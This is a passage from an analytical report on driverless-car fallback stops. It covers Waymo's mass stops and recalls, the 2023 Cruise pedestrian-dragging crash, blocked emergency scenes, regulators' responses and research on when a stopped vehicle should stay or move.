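The alert might not have prevented the jams. Traffic signals had been dark since noon, but the alert responds to a rise in requests, and Waymo says the large increase came at about 5 PM. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. An alert could have shortened that delay, but the cars would still have had to leave the area. A company monitoring for power outages, rather than for a rise in requests, could have acted hours earlier.

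Waymo has released no figures on how often its cars now ask for confirmation, or on collisions and near misses at dark signals before and after the change. Waymo describes the 7,000 crossings as successful, which is some evidence that the cars can handle dark signals. Even if none of them ended in a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,300. A person had first approved an unknown number of the crossings, so they are weaker evidence about cars that decide alone.

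SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car, how long the stopped cars blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity. Any outside estimate of the queue depends on the number of staff per car. SFMTA has asked the commission to reject Waymo's claim that the length and location of such stops are confidential.

State rules now address the slow response to emergency services. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, and standards for remote staff. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars away from a zone within two minutes. On December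 20, the city's dispatcher was still on hold about the car blocking the street 21 minutes after the city had sent Waymo a message to avoid the second fire. Even with a faster response, a car boxed in by other stopped cars cannot follow an instruction to leave.

### New mass stops in 2026

Waymo's changes dealt mainly with dark signals, but its cars later stopped in large numbers for other reasons. Over the Fourth of July holiday, some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

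These events have different causes, and a more decisive setting would not have helped a car with an empty battery and might have made things worse for one facing deep water. In each, as in the blackout, a single disturbance affected many cars at once, so planning for each cause separately will always miss the next cause. SFMTA made a similar argument when it asked for emergency plans that companies test in exercises with the city, citing earthquakes as an obvious case.

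Meanwhile, on August 14, 2026, CPUC staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

### Cars that went on when they should have stopped

Waymo's cars were too hesitant at dark signals, but they were also too quick to pass school buses. Ten days before the blackout, the company filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), about cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to the report, Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Making every abort stricter or looser would therefore have improved one of these behaviours and worsened the other.

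In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an update had fixed Waymo's school bus problem, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones, and the company recalled its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the car could fail to recognise the construction zone, or it could wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car entered one danger while avoiding another, as Zoox's cars did when they braked for a rider behind them.

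The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. That week, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Officers do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, admits from his own experience that the manoeuvre confuses drivers who have never seen it, but argues that they would still approach cautiously and let the police car lead.

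California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). It said the entries had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective remedy. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets too, to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

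On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries and had no permanent remedy by the end of the month, so for now it keeps the cars off freeways. The second concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars on November 6.

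The evidence does not support blaming these failures on the more decisive behaviour that Waymo introduced after the blackout. The confirmation checks applied to dark traffic signals, which freeways do not have, and NHTSA's document gives other causes for the construction-zone incidents in May. The junction recall is more similar to the blackout, because police also directed traffic at dark signals that evening. But Waymo's explanation is that the car lost sight of the officer, and none of the regulators' statements or news reports attributes the collision to the change.

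The freeway ban is a very strict abort threshold, applied to a whole fleet on one type of road. It prevents every incident in a closed freeway lane, but passengers lose the faster route and the cars drive more miles on city streets, where there are more pedestrians. Weighing the ban's benefits against its drawbacks would require the number of freeway trips, the number of closed lanes the cars passed correctly, and the crash rate on the streets they now use instead. Waymo has published 11 incidents in closed lanes over about six weeks, but not the number of freeway miles or closures.

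## Stopping as the fallback: the Cruise pedestrian case and blocked emergency scenes

Most driverless cars rely on some form of stopping when they cannot continue a trip, as Waymo's cars did when they waited at dark signals. The engineering body SAE International calls this stopped state a minimal risk condition in J3016, its vocabulary for automated driving. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) quotes J3016's wording as a "stable stopped" condition "to reduce the risk of crash" and points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible.

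*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) explains that using stopping as a fallback assumes a car that moves less is less likely to hurt anyone. This is reasonable for a car whose sensors have failed on a quiet street, but less so if an ambulance needs the lane or the car has to keep driving to reach its stopping place.

The abort threshold determines only whether the car breaks off its trip. The designer must also decide where and how the car stops, and when it may move again. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

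### The crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman walked into a crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the lane of an empty Cruise car, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned on the crash, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table follows Exponent's timeline, in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

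| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
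| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the wheels' rotation and begins a final stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car did abort. Its software was no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead and braked hard. Whether it should have braked sooner is disputed. Exponent concluded that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But Exponent also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that, so the two statements are hard to reconcile.

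Koopman also criticises what the car did earlier. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. A stricter threshold for slowing near pedestrians might have prevented the first impact. The dragging had a different cause, since the car had already braked to a stop by then.

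### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the decision depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was on the car, and how severe the impact seemed. Exponent found that two errors led to the decision to pull over.

The software first misjudged where the car had hit the woman. Just before the collision, she was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. It rated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, so it had the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

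The second error was in the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the mislabelling led the software to reject the position and drive on to find another. If either error had been absent, the car would probably have stayed still.

When choosing how to respond, Cruise's software put every object that was not a vehicle in the same category as a pedestrian, so better recognition of pedestrians would not by itself have changed the response. The car drove on after hitting something that the software already had to treat as a possible person. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

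What ended the dragging was a second abort, triggered by a fault in the car's own motion. The left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, so the software put the car in what Cruise called a degraded state. The company had five such states, each with its own fallback:

| State | Condition of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Keep working until the end of the shift |
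| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, with stricter limits if needed, and return for repair |
| 3 | Reduced performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Main driving system partly lost | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Main driving system lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

The scale is sensible for mechanical and software faults, because a car that can barely steer should not keep driving to find a place to park. But it ranks the car's remaining ability to drive, and this car could still drive while dragging a pedestrian. It might have gone much further without the wheel fault. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise's chief executive reportedly told colleagues that the cars were programmed to look for a stopping place for up to 100 feet or a full block.

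### What a few seconds of waiting would have cost

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. One of them later described seeing the woman on the hood and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited, the staff might have told it to stay where it was. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if this holds up traffic.

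He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticized robotaxis for blocking it. In August 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and clogged its narrow streets. Neither commissioned report establishes why Cruise chose the setting. If he is right, pressure to keep cars from blocking roads contributed to the worse harm in the pedestrian case.

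The cost rule can be applied to this choice too. Let *B* be the harm of blocking the lane, *D* the harm of dragging someone, and *q* the probability that someone is trapped. Moving is the better choice only if

*q* < *B*/*D*.

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.01%. Right after hitting an unidentified object, no reasonable estimate would be that low. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

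A car can wait far longer than five seconds for a person to respond, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. The longer wait increases *B*, but blocking a lane is still much less harmful than driving over someone. Long waits are a reason to employ more remote staff or improve the sensors under the car.

### The recall and the missing rates

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software. NHTSA (2023) identified the danger as additional movement after a crash, which can injure someone or cause another crash. Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses how to respond, and said the updated car would have stayed still on October 2. The filing describes no change to how early the car brakes for a pedestrian, so the remedy corrected only the fallback.

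Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles by then. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between about 5% and 39%. The crash is therefore compatible with the estimate, especially with a rate of one every 10 million miles, but one event cannot confirm it.

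The day after the crash, the chief executive reportedly called it an extremely rare "edge case", and the company kept its cars on the road. But an event that is rare for each car can be common across a fleet. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 47.5 million miles annually. By Cruise's estimate, it would have such a crash somewhere between once every two years and five times a year, approximately. Cruise stopped its driverless service on October 26, two days after California suspended its permits.

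An engineer comparing fallbacks would also want to know how often the cars had pulled over after a collision and how often this made things worse, but neither the recall filing nor the public parts of the two reports include those numbers. Crash reports might not have included them either, since Koopman notes that the reports Cruise sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash left out the dragging. He also recommends assuming that the commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light, and parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted.

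### Stops at emergency scenes, in storms and in traffic lanes

The Cruise car did harm by moving after it had stopped. Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of trouble in their review, and most of them concern vehicles that stopped in a bad place:

- In Austin in 2026, a Waymo car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered the car away by hand. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital.
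- Also in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over during severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.
- In San Francisco, robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes and held up buses, light rail and streetcars.

Stopping was probably the right decision in the storm, but the cars stopped in poor places. Making them less likely to abort could have kept them driving in conditions they were not designed for. A map of acceptable stopping places that excluded ramps would have addressed the problem more directly. The ambulance case is harder to interpret, since a brief description is not enough to tell whether the car stopped because of uncertainty, a fault, or people in its way.

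The review's table has 11 entries, but some describe a single event and others a recurring problem, so 11 is not a count of incidents. One entry concerns a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. Four involve vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still, including the Cruise car and one that drove away from police officers. The table is good evidence that a fallback can fail in many ways, but it gives no rates, so it cannot show which failures are common. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently.

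They also blame a car's sudden stop for the additional harm to a pedestrian pinned under its tyre. This appears to be the Cruise crash, and if so, the explanation is wrong. Exponent's timeline shows that the car's first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, and that it dragged her only after it began to move again. Blaming the stop implies that the car should have kept going, whereas the timeline suggests that it should have stayed still.

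Tandon and colleagues want driverless cars to understand people who direct traffic, such as police officers and firefighters. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. That is promising, but it was tested under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and smoke or rain would probably make it less accurate. A car that misreads a signal to stay back could enter an emergency scene instead of blocking the road to it.

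### The regulator's demand in July 2026

On July 8, 2026, the head of NHTSA said that self-driving car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Driverless cars had been driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, according to Popa (*NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). The agency told developers to present solutions by the end of the month. It reasoned that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public" (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

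The two complaints call for different corrections. A car that drives into an emergency scene has failed to abort, while one that blocks an ambulance may have aborted and then stayed in the wrong place. If a company only made its cars stop sooner near flashing lights, fewer would enter emergency scenes, but more might block the roads leading to them. To reduce both problems, a car has to stop early and be able to pull aside or back away when asked.

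*NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency workers in San Francisco and Austin told the regulator that the cars, Waymo's in particular, seemed to be "backsliding". They may be right, and they see failures that companies may not record. But a growing fleet produces more incidents even if each car performs as well as before. If the number of cars doubles and the number of blocked ambulances rises by half, the rate per car has fallen by a quarter, although the city's emergency services are worse off. A company could settle whether its cars are getting worse by counting the active emergency scenes they encountered and how many of those scenes they obstructed.

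A week later, the administration was working on new requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), city transport officials have since asked for a national framework that meets the needs of cities and emergency workers.

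### When neither staying nor moving is acceptable

After a car stops, a person or system has to decide whether it should stay there. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, argue that most research and regulation doesn't cover what happens after the stop, so they studied it. They consider privately owned cars supported by a remote operator, who can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it limp to a better place.

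They listed nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop, from a failed power supply to sudden ice, and worked through five of them in two group sessions with up to eight participants. For each of the five, they drew a scenario tree that starts from the cause and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final state. After a fault on a motorway, for example, the questions could be whether the car can still steer, whether the operator has a stable connection, and whether the shoulder is within reach.

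On a motorway, stopping in a traffic lane is usually dangerous, so the operator has a strong reason to move the car. But moving it adds other dangers. The connection could drop halfway, the damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, or it could surprise drivers who expected it to stay still. On a city street, the difference in speed between the stopped car and other traffic is smaller, so the operator has more time and less reason to take a risk. A place that was safe at first can also become dangerous as traffic changes.

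The trees have no probabilities, but a simple comparison shows how the choice could work. Suppose a stopped car has a risk *r* of being hit in each minute, help will take *T* minutes, and moving it has a one-off risk *m* of an equally bad crash. For small risks, moving is better if

*rT* > *m*.

If *r* is 0.1% and *m* is 2%, the car should stay when help is 10 minutes away, since the risk of waiting is about 1%. It should move when help is 30 minutes away, since that risk rises to about 3%. Slow remote assistance therefore also makes an abort more harmful.

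Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1%. With help 30 minutes away, staying has a risk of 3% and moving has a risk of 2%, so both are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin conclude that operators may face this choice, and that it could also cause legal problems. In the example, moving is still the better option, but the car had already made the mistake of entering a road where it had no acceptable place to stop.

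Kröger and Brettin therefore suggest letting a car drive itself only where a fallback stop would be acceptable, even if it can drive well elsewhere. This would exclude some roads, such as a long bridge without a shoulder, that the car would cross safely on almost every trip. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often the car has to stop. They cite criteria from earlier work for judging a fallback, namely how often the car uses it, how dangerous the resulting position is, and how readily someone can resolve the situation, but they do not estimate any of these in their own study.

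### A road-works truck with an easy fallback

Stopping works better if designers choose a task that suits it. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, studied a driverless truck that follows a road-works vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways. The truck drives at up to 12 km/h and normally stays about 90 m behind. If it goes outside its operating limits, it switches to a mode called Safe Halt.

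At 12 km/h, a truck braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 1.4 m. It is already on the shoulder, where a driver in trouble would want to be, so it doesn't need to search for a stopping place. The main drawback of an unnecessary stop may be that the work crew moves ahead and loses the truck's protection.

The analysis rated each danger by how severe it was, how often the situation arose, and how easily people could avoid harm. Steering too sharply received the highest rating on the car industry's scale, because the truck could enter a motorway lane. Failing to detect an obstacle and stop received the lowest rating, which requires only ordinary quality control, because the truck moved so slowly that people could generally get out of the way.

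For the driverless modes, the resulting safety goals require that the truck can always brake to a standstill and does not speed up unintentionally, but none specifically forbids unneeded braking. A general goal forbids unintended changes of mode, which would include some needless switches to Safe Halt, so the designers did not treat every unneeded stop as harmless.

The original plan also let the truck use the right-hand lane to drive around obstacles, but the designers dropped this because it was too difficult for the project's resources. The decision kept the truck almost entirely in places where stopping is a good fallback, much as Kröger and Brettin recommend. A robotaxi company cannot fully copy this approach, because passengers want to travel at normal speeds on ordinary streets.

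### What the rules require of a fallback stop

European rules require a driverless car to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre when it can no longer handle the driving or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU law also allows a fully automated car to move again only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

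Germany requires a technical supervisor to check the manoeuvres that a stopped car proposes and to approve or choose one. If the car requests an alternative, the supervisor must suggest it. Swiss rules are stricter about direct control and allow only a driver who is physically present to move a car that cannot leave its position by itself. The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires human involvement whenever a car resumes its trip after reaching a minimal risk condition.

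None of these rules gives detailed guidance on how to compare the danger of staying with the danger of moving, or on what to do with a partly working car. The EU leaves the operating procedure to the manufacturer, and US federal policy has relied on manufacturers' voluntary safety assessments. California's two-minute limit for directing cars away from an emergency zone is more specific.

A rule about leaving a stopped position might not have prevented the Cruise dragging. The car had stood still for only a twentieth of a second, and its software did not treat the location as an acceptable place to stop, so the company could have argued that the car was still on its way to a minimal risk condition. Koopman proposes a requirement that would cover this case, under which a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may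 be underneath it.
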